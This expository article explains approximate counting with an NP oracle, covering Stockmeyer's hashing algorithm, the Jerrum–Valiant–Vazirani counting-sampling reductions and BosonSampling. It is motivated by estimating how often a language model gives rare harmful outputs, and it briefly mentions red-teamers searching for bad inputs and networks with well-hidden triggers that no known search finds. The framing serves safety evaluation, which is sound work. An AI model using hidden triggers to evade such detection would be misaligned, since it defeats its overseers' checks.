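# Approximate counting with an NP oracle and the estimation of rare outputs

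## The problem: estimating a rare output, and what an NP oracle is

Approximate counting is the task of estimating, to within a small percentage, how many solutions a computational problem has when there are far too many candidates to check one by one. It is part of computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. The main results date from the 1980s. In 1983, Larry Stockmeyer showed that such an estimate requires only randomness and an "NP oracle", an imagined device that determines in one step, without error, whether a given formula has a solution. In 1986, Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that a method for estimating the number of solutions yields a method for drawing a random solution, and vice versa.

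These theorems bear on the question of how often a program, or a neural network, gives a particular rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain why this matters. Training makes a model behave well on average, but the model can still give very bad outputs on very rare inputs, and those inputs can become much more common when it is used outside its training conditions or someone searches for them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that should never propose a plan leading to large-scale harm, paired with a second program that recognises such plans.

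### A probability that is a count

Write M for the model, D for the distribution of its inputs, and C for a checker that returns 1 on the output of interest and 0 on every other output. The quantity to estimate is

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

Suppose that a program can sample from D. The program needs some source of randomness, say n fair coin flips, and it turns the string r of flips into an input x = G(r). If the model is deterministic, everything after the flips is deterministic too, and one can fold generator, model and checker into a single function f(r) = C(M(G(r))), whose value is 0 or 1. All 2^n strings are equally likely, and therefore

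p = (number of strings r with f(r) = 1) / 2^n.

A bad input is any such string, or the model input it generates when the difference does not matter. The set-up excludes very little. The Alignment Research Center observes that even the strategy of a team trying to provoke bad behaviour, perhaps using other AI systems to rewrite its prompts, is a function from random noise to inputs. Many language models choose each word at random, and they also fit if the string r includes their coin flips. A bad input is then a prompt together with the flips that lead from it to the output. With n fair coin flips, every probability is a multiple of 2^-n, so a probability such as 1/3 must be rounded, but more flips can make the rounding error as small as needed.

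A Boolean formula is about the smallest model there is. The Alignment Research Center gives this one, with five variables and three clauses:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Each clause fails on exactly 4 of the 32 possible assignments, and no assignment makes two clauses fail at once. That leaves 20 satisfying assignments, so a random assignment satisfies the formula with probability 20/32 = 5/8.

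*Counting Problems* (Trevisan, 2010) also describes the standard translation from programs to formulas. The translation first turns the program into a circuit whose size is roughly the square of the program's running time. It then gives every gate its own variable and ties that variable to the gate's inputs with at most four clauses. Once the input bits are set, only one value of each gate variable satisfies these clauses, so the formula has exactly as many satisfying assignments as the program has bad inputs. Estimating a rare output and counting the satisfying assignments of a formula are therefore the same problem.

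### What plain sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw N random inputs, run the model on each, and report the fraction that are bad. If p = 2^-40, the first bad input appears after an average of 2^40 draws, or about 1.1 × 10^12. Even after that many draws, there is a 37% chance of having seen no bad inputs.

A single hit still gives a poor estimate of p. The number of hits in N draws has a binomial distribution with mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). For small p, the relative standard deviation of the estimate is therefore about 1/√(Np), and reducing it to ε takes about 1/(ε²p) draws. At p = 2^-40, an error of 10% requires 1.1 × 10^14 draws, and an error of 1% requires a hundred times more. A machine that ran the model a million times a second would need about thirteen days to expect one hit, three and a half years for the 10% estimate, and some 350 years for the 1% estimate.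 With far fewer than 1/p draws, the estimate is almost always zero. As Wu and Hilton point out, a probability of 10^-10 cannot be distinguished from one of 10^-20 using a sample much too small to catch the event.

About 2,500 samples are enough to estimate any probability p with a standard deviation of at most 0.01. But we already know that a rare output's probability is within 0.01 of zero, so this small absolute error doesn't help. We need a small relative error, which is the error as a fraction of the true value, to distinguish 10^-12 from 10^-15. Over 10^13 requests, a system would produce about ten bad outputs at the first probability, but would have only about a 1% chance of producing even one at the second. The goal is therefore an (ε, δ) estimate, which is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

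The number of samples needed to estimate p grows with 1/p. With n random bits, the smallest nonzero p is 2^-n, and for a p that small, sampling is no faster than trying every string.

### NP, #P and the oracle

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, when its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. "Does f have a bad input?" is in NP because a bad input is itself a certificate, which we can check by running f on it. A "no" has no obvious certificate. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment, is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one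 for every problem in NP. The P versus NP question is whether such algorithms exist.

Valiant introduced the counting version of NP, called #P (pronounced "sharp P"), in 1979. Each problem in NP has a corresponding problem in #P, which is to count the certificates. Counting the bad inputs of f is one such problem.

Oracles are used to study how much being able to solve one problem would help with another. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow 2005), a survey of Stockmeyer's work, describes the usual model, in which a machine writes a question on a special tape, gets back a yes or a no, and can use that answer to choose its next question. An NP oracle answers any question in NP this way in a single step. These yes-or-no answers are enough to find a bad input of f. An algorithm first asks whether f has any bad input. If it does, the algorithm asks whether one begins with 0, sets the first bit to 0 if the answer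 is yes and to 1 if it is no, and then finds each remaining bit in the same way. If f takes 40 random bits, this finds a bad input in 41 questions, while random sampling would take an expected 2^40 runs if there were only one. The class BPP^NP contains the problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve, with a small probability of error, when it can consult an NP oracle.

Oracles also generate the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that Albert Meyer and Stockmeyer introduced in 1972. The first level is NP. The second, Σ₂, contains the problems an NP machine can solve with an NP oracle, and each later level is defined the same way, with an oracle for the level below. Each level adds an alternation between "there is" and "for all". For example, whether a network has some bad input is a first-level question, and whether some setting of its weights leaves it with no bad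 inputs is a second-level one. If P equalled NP, every level would equal P. Most theorists expect the levels to be distinct, and they treat a proof that some assumption would make the hierarchy "collapse" to a finite level as strong evidence against the assumption.

### Where the estimate sits

Estimating p with relative error is NP-hard, by an argument Fortnow credits to Stockmeyer. If f has no bad input, then p = 0, and the only number within a factor 1 + ε of zero is zero. If f has at least one bad input, every acceptable estimate is positive. Anyone who can make the estimate can therefore decide satisfiability, even if the estimate is allowed to be off by a factor of a million.

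Estimating the number of bad inputs remains hard even when there is guaranteed to be at least one. Given any f, we can build a new function with 101 extra bits. The new function returns 1 when the first extra bit is 1 and f returns 1 on the original bits, whatever the other hundred extra bits are. It also returns 1 when all the bits, old and new, are zero, so it always has at least one bad input. It has exactly one if f has none, and more than 2^100 otherwise. Even an estimate of this number that was off by a factor of 10^15 in either direction would be enough to tell whether f has any bad inputs.

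Some #P-complete counting problems, which are as hard as any problem in #P, can still be approximated efficiently. One example is counting the ways to pair off everyone in two equal groups, given who is willing to be paired with whom. Finding one such pairing is easy, and Fortnow notes that Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found an efficient randomized algorithm that approximates the count. But a count can be hard to approximate even when finding one solution is easy. For formulas with two variables per clause, a satisfying assignment is easy to find, but Trevisan notes that approximating the number of satisfying assignments is NP-hard.

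Stockmeyer's theorem gives the upper bound for programs in general. A randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can estimate p with relative error below ε in time polynomial in the size of f and in 1/ε. It does this by randomly shrinking the set of bad inputs until few enough remain to count. The running time no longer includes the factor 1/p, which makes plain sampling impractical for rare outputs. Relative-error estimation is thus NP-hard and lies in BPP^NP, and these bounds are close by the standards of the field.

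Computing p exactly requires counting the bad inputs exactly, which is #P-hard. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for #P can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Approximate counting needs no more than the third level, as Trevisan explains, so if it were as hard as exact counting, the hierarchy would collapse. Much of the difficulty of exact counting lies in getting the last digit right. The first half of Toda's proof uses randomness to reduce the whole hierarchy to the question of whether a count is even or odd, which can't be determined from an estimate that is accurate to 1%.

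### What "only NP-hard" claims

Calling the estimation of a rare output "only NP-hard" is imprecise, because NP-hardness is a lower bound and the "only" depends on Stockmeyer's upper bound. Together, the two bounds compare the worst-case difficulty of estimation with that of satisfiability. A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would let us estimate any p to within a fixed percentage in polynomial time. Nobody has shown that it would also make exact counting easy.

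The comparison does not bound the actual running time, since a polynomial number of oracle queries is useless in practice if each takes a century to answer. It also does not hold case by case. Stockmeyer's algorithm queries the oracle about whether f has a bad input that satisfies random side conditions, and these conditions may make the search very hard even when f's bad inputs are otherwise easy to find. Nor does worst-case hardness show that the estimate is hard for any particular network, which may have a structure that makes it easy.

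Several results of 2026 are related to this problem, but none changes the known relations between the complexity classes. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability for formulas with three variables per clause takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm also counts the solutions exactly, in time 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) times a polynomial, which is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. The result has no practical effect, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind this bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The algorithm is even less suited to estimating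 rare outputs, because n then includes a variable for every gate of the translated program. With forty random bits and a network of millions of gates, trying all 2^40 strings could be faster even if the asymptotic saving appeared at small n.

A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The theorem concerns the permanent, a #P-complete function of a matrix, and rules out polynomial-size circuits that compute it using only addition and multiplication. Ordinary computation may be more powerful than these circuits, and it is still unknown whether polynomial-time algorithms can compute #P functions (Fortnow, 2026, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity). P versus NP was also still open in early December. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. But Scott Aaronson,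 another complexity theorist, has come to feel that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far" (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

Resolving whether P equals NP might matter less in practice than one would expect. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, while P ≠ NP could coexist with programs that do well on the problems people care about. The usefulness of Stockmeyer's theorem for a real model therefore depends on what replaces the oracle.

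The closest substitute for an NP oracle is a SAT solver, a program that either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that there is none, with no useful bound on its running time. The counting tool ApproxMC uses a SAT solver in place of the oracle, and NPAQ applies the same approach to binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. CountingProVe relies on a network verifier, which proves properties of a trained network directly. These tools all search completely, meaning that if they finish without finding a solution, none exists. Optimizers and the gradient-guided search that researchers use on language models are incomplete, so their failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. For some functions, such as the cryptographic hash SHA-256 or a network with a well-hidden trigger, no known search finds the bad inputs.

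## Stockmeyer's counting algorithm with a perfect oracle

Stockmeyer's algorithm estimates the size of a set by halving it at random until only a few dozen members remain, then doubling the remaining count once for each halving. If 55 halvings leave about 32 bad inputs, there were about 32 × 2^55 = 2^60 to begin with. The algorithm uses the NP oracle only to determine whether enough bad inputs remain after the halvings.

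### Where the method came from

The halving depends on hash functions, which scatter long strings across a set of shorter ones. In the late 1970s Larry Carter and Mark Wegman described families of simple hash functions from which a program can pick one at random with a modest number of coin flips. In *A Complexity Theoretic Approach to Randomness*, Sipser (1983) used such functions to bound the size of a set.

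Jeřábek (2008), in *Approximate counting by hashing in bounded arithmetic*, explains Sipser's idea with random linear maps on bit strings. Suppose a random map sends a set of s strings to strings of t bits, where 2^t is at least 2s. Any given member of the set shares its hash value with another member with probability at most s/2^t, which is at most 1/2. If we draw t such maps independently, the expected number of members that collide under every map is at most s/2^t, which is less than one. So there are t maps such that each member is separated from all the others by at least one of them. Any t maps can separate at most t × 2^t members in this way, so the existence of such maps proves an upper bound on the size of the set. The bound is loose, since for a set of 2^60 strings, t is 61 and the bound is 122 times the true size.

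Whether such maps exist is a question of the form "there are maps such that for all members", which belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Stockmeyer built on this to approximate every function in #P in *The Complexity of Approximate Counting* (1983), and returned to the subject in *On Approximation Algorithms for #P* (1985). Fortnow states the theorem both for a deterministic algorithm that uses an oracle for the second level and for a randomized one that uses only an NP oracle. The NP oracle is enough for the randomized algorithm because a random hash function is almost always good enough, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for one.

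### Halving a set with XOR constraints

An XOR constraint is a random condition on the parity of some of the input bits. Flip a coin aᵢ for each of the n bits and one more coin b, and require

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = b (mod 2).

The inputs that meet all m constraints imposed so far form a cell. The constraints define a hash function h from n bits to m bits, and the cell is the set of inputs x with h(x) = 0.

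Any fixed input meets a constraint with probability 1/2, because the coin b is fair. Two different inputs x and y differ in some bit i, and the coin aᵢ determines whether the two sums on the left have the same parity. Both inputs therefore meet the constraint with probability 1/4, as if they had separate coins. After m constraints, each input is in the cell with probability 2^-m and each pair of inputs with probability 2^-2m. This property is called pairwise independence. Larger groups of inputs can be correlated, but the argument below uses only pairwise independence.

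Pairwise independence requires few coin flips. For n = 100, choosing a set of 55 constraints takes 55 × 101 = 5,555 flips, while choosing a completely random subset of the inputs would take one flip for each of the 2^100 strings.

It is also easy to lose. Suppose the bad inputs are exactly the strings whose first 40 bits are all 1, so there are 2^60 of them. If we cut the space down by fixing the first 55 bits at random, the resulting cell has the right size and contains 32 bad inputs on average. But that average is useless, because the cell almost always contains none and once in 2^40 attempts contains 2^45. With 55 random XOR constraints instead, exactly 32 bad inputs remain about 97% of the time.

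### The hashing lemma

The algorithm relies on a lemma that holds for any set of inputs. Trevisan presents it as a simplified version of the Leftover Hash Lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in 1989.

**Lemma.** Let S be a set of n-bit strings, and draw m random XOR constraints. If |S| ≥ 4 × 2^m / ε², then with probability at least 3/4, the number of strings in S that satisfy all m constraints differs from |S|/2^m by at most ε|S|/2^m.

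To prove it, let X_a be 1 if the string a is in the cell and 0 otherwise. The number of survivors is N, the sum of X_a over all a in S. Each X_a has mean 2^-m, so N has mean

μ = |S| / 2^m.

The variance of X_a is at most the mean of its square, and X_a² = X_a, so this variance is at most 2^-m. Because the X_a are pairwise independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, which is at most μ. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a random variable lands far from its mean by the variance divided by the square of the distance. Here it gives

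Pr[ |N − μ| ≥ εμ ] ≤ μ / (εμ)² = 1 / (ε²μ).

The condition on |S| means that μ is at least 4/ε², so the right-hand side is at most 1/4. ∎

The final bound depends only on μ, the expected number of survivors, and not on n or the size of S. Like the oracle method, plain sampling needs about 1/ε² hits for a relative error of ε. But a sampler has to draw about 1/p inputs for each hit, and the oracle makes those draws unnecessary.

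### The test and the scan

Trevisan builds the algorithm from a test that roughly compares the number of bad inputs with 2^k. The test must output yes, with high probability, if there are at least 2^(k+1) bad inputs, and no if there are fewer than 2^k. In between, it may output either.

For k ≥ 6, the test draws m = k − 5 random XOR constraints and queries the oracle once to determine whether at least 48 bad inputs satisfy all of them. This is an NP question because 48 distinct bad inputs that satisfy the constraints are a certificate, which one can check by running f on each input and verifying the parities.

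The threshold 48 is midway between the two cases that the test must separate. If there are at least 2^(k+1) bad inputs, the expected number of survivors is at least 64, and the lemma with ε = 1/4 shows that at least 48 survive with probability 3/4. If there are fewer than 2^k, the expected number is below 32. The lemma doesn't apply directly when the set is much smaller, so the proof adds strings until the set has exactly 2^k members. This can only increase the number of survivors, and the lemma with ε = 1/2 shows that even the padded set rarely has 48 or more survivors.

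For k up to 5, the test needs no hashing. It queries the oracle directly on whether f has at least 2^k bad inputs, a threshold of at most 32, so the result is exact.

The algorithm runs the test for k = 0, 1, 2, ..., n + 1. If the answer is no at k = 0, there are no bad inputs and the output is zero. Otherwise the output is 2^i, where i is the first k for which the answer is no. If every test was right, the yes at i − 1 means there are at least 2^(i−1) bad inputs, and the no at i means there are fewer than 2^(i+1). The output is therefore within a factor of 2 of the true number.

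Now take a function with n = 100 input bits and 2^60 bad inputs, so that p = 2^-40. At this probability, plain sampling needed over 10^14 runs for an estimate good to 10%. The answers change from yes to no around k = 60:

| k | XOR constraints | Expected survivors | Required answer | Chance that one run errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 53 | 128 | yes | at most 1/50 |
| 59 | 54 | 64 | yes | at most 1/4 |
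| 60 | 55 | 32 | either | none |
| 61 | 56 | 16 | no | at most 1/64 |
| 62 | 57 | 8 | no | at most 1/200 |

The oracle first answers no at k = 60 or k = 61, so the algorithm outputs 2^60 or 2^61. Dividing by 2^100 gives an estimate for p of 2^-40 or 2^-39. The output 2^60 is much more likely, because a cell with 32 expected survivors contains 48 or more with probability at most 1/8. If the count were 1.5 × 2^60, about 48 bad inputs would survive at k = 60 and the algorithm could output either value, but both would be within a factor of 1.5 of the true count.

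A single run of the test can be wrong up to a quarter of the time, which is too often for the 96 hashed tests that the scan uses in this example. Trevisan therefore repeats each test with fresh constraints and takes the majority answer. By a standard bound on majority votes, 49 repetitions bring the error probability of each test below 1/400, so all 96 tests are right with probability at least 76%. More repetitions can bring the overall failure probability below any chosen δ > 0, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

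### From a factor of 2 to 10%

An estimate within a factor of 2 is already enough to distinguish 10^-12 from 10^-15. To sharpen it without new analysis, the algorithm joins c copies of the formula φ with "and", giving each copy its own variables. An assignment satisfies the combined formula exactly when it satisfies every copy, so if φ has t satisfying assignments, the combined formula has t^c. Taking the c-th root of an estimate of t^c within a factor of 2 gives an estimate of t within a factor of 2^(1/c).

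Eight copies of the formula reduce the error factor to 2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09, within the 10% target. In the example, the joint formula has 800 input bits and (2^60)^8 = 2^480 satisfying assignments. The oracle first answers "no" at k = 480 or 481, so the eighth root of the algorithm's output is 2^60 or 1.09 × 2^60. The estimate of p is therefore 9.1 × 10^-13 or 9.9 × 10^-13, and the first is correct. Reducing the error to 1% takes 70 copies.

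In general the number of copies grows as 1/ε, so the running time of the whole algorithm is polynomial in 1/ε. More copies also make the formulas larger. The oracle must decide whether 48 assignments to the joint formula survive, and each assignment contains eight inputs to f, so a single query includes 384 copies of f. If f is a neural network with its checker, the query describes 384 networks, and for an error of 1% it describes 3,360.

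The lemma can also be used more directly, by leaving more survivors in the cell and counting them. About 4/ε² survivors are enough for an error of ε, which means 400 for 10% and 40,000 for 1%. Copying scales better in theory, but ApproxMC counts survivors because a SAT solver can produce them one at a time.

### How many queries the algorithm needs

Testing every value of k takes a number of tests proportional to n. Binary search is much faster, and it works because the answers change from yes to no, with at most one value of k in between where either answer is allowed. When n = 100, the first no has 102 possible positions, and binary search finds it in seven tests. The eight-copy formula has 802 possible positions and needs ten tests. Repeating each test 31 times keeps the chance of any error below a quarter, so the 10% estimate takes 310 queries.

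The number of repetitions need not grow with n, because errors quickly become rare on both sides of the crossing, as the table shows. In the example, the Chebyshev bounds for all values of k outside the permitted gap add up to less than 1/3, so running each test once gives an acceptable output with probability greater than 2/3. For any fixed δ, a fixed number of repetitions is then enough, and the total number of queries is of order log n.

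Stockmeyer also proved that every algorithm of this kind needs at least about log₂ n queries. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) describe the model in which this bound holds in *Approximate Model Counting*. The algorithm may choose any set A of inputs, however complicated, and ask the oracle whether A contains a solution of the formula. For a fixed ε, the algorithm must be able to give about n different estimates, one for each order of magnitude. Each query returns one bit, so the possible runs form a binary tree with an estimate at the end of each branch. A binary tree with n ends has at least one branch of length log₂ n or more. Randomness does not help much, because for some fixed setting of its coin flips, a randomized algorithm must still be right in most of the n cases.

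Real SAT solvers also return a solution when there is one, so an answer can carry n bits instead of one, and the tree argument no longer applies. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the number of queries must still be at least order log n, up to a factor of log log n.

None of these numbers depends on p. If the function in the example had 2^10 bad inputs instead of 2^60, p would be 2^-90 and plain sampling would take 2^50 times as long. Binary search would still use seven tests, and there would be fewer constraints, since the crossing would come at about five instead of 55. The rarest outputs, those with at most a few dozen bad inputs, need no constraints.

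### The questions that reach the oracle

The tests with k of 6 or more check whether enough bad inputs of f also satisfy m random parity conditions, which can be very different from checking whether f has a bad input at all. At the crossing in the example, there are 55 conditions, each involving about 50 of the 100 input bits. Flipping any one bit of a survivor breaks about half of the conditions, so the strings next to a survivor are almost never survivors. A search that improves a candidate by small changes therefore gets no guidance from these constraints, even if it easily finds bad inputs of the original f.

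For a perfect oracle this makes no difference, because every NP question takes one step.

The oracle must also be right when it answers no. If it missed some survivors, it would answer no too early, and the estimate would be too low.

### An application: sampling the output of a quantum device

Outside counting, the theorem is best known for its use in an argument that classical computers cannot simulate certain quantum devices. The argument depends on estimating how often a program gives one particular, very rare output.

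*The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (Aaronson and Arkhipov, 2010) studies a device that sends N identical photons through a network of beamsplitters and phaseshifters and then detects where they come out. BosonSampling is the task of drawing outputs with the same probabilities as the device. The probability of each output depends on the permanent of an N × N matrix that the network determines. The permanent is a sum over all N! ways to pick one entry from each row and column, where each term is the product of the entries picked. In the simplest case, the probability is the square of the permanent's absolute value.

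Aaronson and Arkhipov suppose that a classical program could do exact BosonSampling in polynomial time. Like any randomized program, it would be a deterministic function of its input (here a network) and a string r of coin flips.

1. Take any real N × N matrix X. After scaling X down, one can build a network with 2N positions in which one particular output has probability p equal to Per(X)² times a known factor. This p is usually exponentially small.
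2. Let f(r) be 1 if the program, run with coin flips r, gives that output, and 0 otherwise. Then p is the fraction of strings r with f(r) = 1.
3. By Stockmeyer's theorem, a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can estimate p with small relative error, and hence Per(X)².
4. But estimating Per(X)² is #P-hard, even to within a constant factor. An algorithm in BPP^NP could then solve every problem in P^#P, and by Toda's theorem the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

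Most theorists therefore conclude that no such program exists. Plain sampling could not replace Stockmeyer's theorem in the third step, because running the program until the output appeared would take exponential time. An estimate with a small absolute error would not help either. Leonid Gurvits found an efficient classical algorithm that estimates the probability of any single output to within ±ε, but Aaronson and Arkhipov point out that zero is usually a good estimate by that standard.

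Stockmeyer's theorem makes relative-error estimates far easier than exact counts, so the fourth step may seem surprising. It depends on X having negative entries, which allow the terms of the permanent to cancel. A relative-error estimate then shows exactly when the sum is zero. If the entries are all nonnegative, so are the terms, and the algorithm of Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda approximates the permanent efficiently without an oracle.

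Aaronson and Arkhipov use this to compute permanents exactly. Let X be a matrix of zeros and ones with a nonzero permanent, rearranged so that its diagonal entries are all 1, and let Y be X without its first row and column. Subtracting r from the top-left entry of X changes the permanent to Per(X) − r Per(Y), which is zero when r = Per(X)/Per(Y). Estimating the square of the new permanent to within a constant factor shows roughly how far r is from this ratio, however small the distance. One can therefore narrow the range for the ratio until it contains only one possible fraction. Applying the same procedure to Y gives Per(Y), and multiplying this by the ratio gives Per(X) exactly. The computation takes a polynomial number of estimates.

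The argument does not show that the quantum device itself can solve #P-hard problems with an NP oracle, because Stockmeyer's algorithm adds XOR constraints to the string r, and a quantum device has no such string. As Aaronson and Arkhipov put it, the device's randomness is "built in", so the algorithm cannot choose or control it.

One can instead try to count the contributions to a quantum amplitude, but some are positive and some negative. Ken Regan describes the resulting problem in a comment on Lipton's *Stockmeyer's Approximate Counting Method* (2009). A question that a quantum computer can answer becomes a question about whether the difference between two counts over v binary variables is close to 2^(v/2), meaning yes, or close to zero, meaning no. The counts themselves can be of order 2^v. Stockmeyer's algorithm can estimate each count to within 1%, but for v = 100 the errors would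 be much larger than a difference of 2^50. Making them small enough would require a relative error of about 2^-50, and so about 2^50 copies of the formula.

The argument also depends on exact sampling, or at least on a program that gets every probability right to within a small factor. A program whose distribution is close to the device's overall could still be completely wrong about the probability of one rare output. If it could identify the output whose probability encodes Per(X)², it could get that probability wrong and still be an excellent sampler by the usual measure. Aaronson and Arkhipov get around this by hiding the matrix in a randomly chosen output, so that the program cannot identify that output. To show that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, they then need two unproved conjectures about the permanents of random matrices. The same difficulty arises outside physics, because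 two programs can be almost indistinguishable on average and still differ by any factor in how often they give a particular rare output.

### Removing the randomness

The only random step in Stockmeyer's algorithm is the choice of constraints. Hirsch and Volkovich (2025), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle*, make this precise by isolating the problem the constraints solve, which is to decide whether a set has at least M members or at most M/2, given that one of these is true. With an oracle for this problem, a deterministic algorithm could count with relative error ε, using either O(n/ε) parallel queries or O(log(n/ε)) sequential ones.

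Shaltiel and Umans (2006) proved in *Pseudorandomness for Approximate Counting and Sampling* that a deterministic algorithm can do as well with an ordinary NP oracle if a hardness assumption holds. Roughly, the assumption is that some problem solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle requires circuits of exponential size, even if the circuits may guess and check a certificate for each answer. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the formula and 1/ε, and can make all its queries at once. Its output is never above the true count and never more than a fraction ε below it. Under this assumption, the algorithm has no failure probability δ, but it still needs the NP oracle.

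Proving this without an assumption looks difficult. According to Fortnow, Stockmeyer constructed an oracle relative to which no deterministic algorithm of this kind can approximate every #P function, so a proof would need techniques that fail when every machine has access to such an oracle. A proof would also settle open questions about circuit size. *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* (Hirsch and Volkovich, 2026) shows that if deterministic approximate counting with an NP oracle is possible, then for every fixed k, P^NP contains a problem that no family of circuits of size n^k can solve. It also cites an earlier result of Barış Aydınlıoğlu, Dan Gutfreund, John Hitchcock and Akinori Kawachi, who derived exponential lower bounds on circuit size for problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle.

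## From counting to sampling and back: the Jerrum–Valiant–Vazirani reductions

Stockmeyer's algorithm estimates the number of bad inputs but does not draw one at random. *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) shows that, for a large class of problems, an approximate counter can be turned into a nearly uniform sampler and vice versa.

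### Self-reducibility

Both reductions fix the input one bit at a time. Write #f for the number of bad inputs of f, and let f₀ and f₁ be the functions that remain after setting the first bit to 0 or 1. Then

#f = #f₀ + #f₁,

and f₀ and f₁ are programs of the same kind as f with one input bit fewer. Rubinfeld and Dour (2026), in *Lecture 11*, call a counting problem downward self-reducible if one can compute its answer by solving smaller instances of the same problem and combining the results in polynomial time.

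Suppose f has four input bits and its bad inputs are 0111, 1011 and 1111. One begins with 0 and two begin with 1. Of those two, one begins with 10 and the other with 11. Continuing to split on the next bit gives a binary tree with a prefix at each node and a complete input at each leaf.

The same method works for prompts, with tokens in place of bits. If a language model generates the prompts, one should fix the tokens from left to right, because the model can continue any given opening but cannot as easily sample prompts with a given ending.

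### From counting to sampling

The sampler draws a random bad input one bit at a time. At each step, it counts the bad inputs that continue the current prefix with 0 and those that continue it with 1, then picks the next bit with probability proportional to its count. In the example, the first bit is 1 with probability 2/3. After a 1, the second bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and the last two bits must both be 1, so 1011 and 1111 each have probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. After a 0, the only possible bad input is 0111, which also has probability 1/3.

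In general, each step's denominator cancels the previous step's numerator, so every bad input is sampled with probability 1/#f. A branch with no bad inputs has probability zero, so the procedure never reaches a dead end.

An approximate counter introduces an error at every step, and the errors multiply. Rubinfeld and Dour show that if each count has a relative error of at most ε/(2n), no bad input comes up more than 1/(1 − ε) times as often as it should. For n = 100 and ε = 10%, each count must be accurate to 0.05%. Counts accurate only to 10% can be useless. If the branches split evenly and the errors always favour the same bad input, that input comes up 1.1^100, or about 14,000, times too often.

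The original sampler needs less accuracy than this. *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions* (Delannoy and Meel, 2022) describes it as calling a counter about 2n times, with a relative error of 1/n each time. These errors can distort a bad input's probability by a factor of about e² ≈ 7, but a rejection step removes the distortion. The sampler has computed the probability q of the path it took, so it can accept the result with probability c/q, where c is a constant small enough to keep this ratio below 1. If every count is within its tolerance, each bad input is then returned with the same probability, q × c/q = c.

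The counter can also fail outright. The correct probability of sampling a particular bad input may be close to 2^-n, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure could multiply that probability many times over. The sampler therefore needs a failure probability below ε/2^n, which takes about n repetitions of each count. With 2n counts, order n repetitions of each and order log n queries per repetition, the sampler makes order n² log n queries in total.

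For text, the counterpart of a branch's count is the probability that a random continuation of the prefix will be bad. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use such values to steer a language model. If we multiply the model's probability for each possible next token by the value of the resulting prefix, then rescale, we get exactly the model's distribution conditional on the output being bad.

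Small errors in the values add up as the output gets longer. Suppose a model picks each token from a, b and c with equal probability, and the event is that c never appears. With the right values, the sampler picks a and b with equal probability. If the value is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a, the sampler picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. After 441 tokens, the expected number of a's is 231 instead of 220.5, a shift of one standard deviation.

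In 1989 Sinclair and Jerrum kept such errors from accumulating by letting the sampler backtrack. Their method is a random walk on the tree of prefixes, with each edge weighted by the estimated number of bad inputs below it. Each step follows one of the edges at the current node with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, the walk visits each node in proportion to the total weight of its edges. A complete bad input has just one edge, whose weight is exactly 1 because running f shows that the input is bad. The walk therefore visits all bad inputs equally often, even if the estimates higher in the tree are wrong. It takes more steps, since it must run until its starting point no longer matters and it spends only about one step in 2n at a complete input. Rohatgi and colleagues adapted the walk to language models.

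### From sampling to counting

The opposite reduction starts with a sampler and estimates one conditional probability at a time:

1. Draw many bad inputs and find the more common value of the first bit.
2. Estimate s₁, the fraction of bad inputs with that value, and fix the bit to it.
3. Draw bad inputs that begin with the fixed bit, and treat the second bit in the same way to get s₂. Continue until all n bits are fixed.
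4. Output 1/(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ).

In the example, 2/3 of the bad inputs begin with 1, so the first bit becomes 1. Half of those have 1 as their second bit. Fixing that bit to 1 leaves only 1111, so the last two fractions are both 1. The count is 1/(2/3 × 1/2) = 3.

Following the more common value ensures that the path ends at a bad input. It also keeps every fraction at least 1/2, or very close to it if sampling error leads to the slightly smaller branch. The size of the fractions matters because sampling controls their absolute error, while the product needs a small relative error. Rubinfeld and Dour estimate each fraction to within ε/8n, which is a relative error of at most ε/4n, and n such errors change the product by less than ε.

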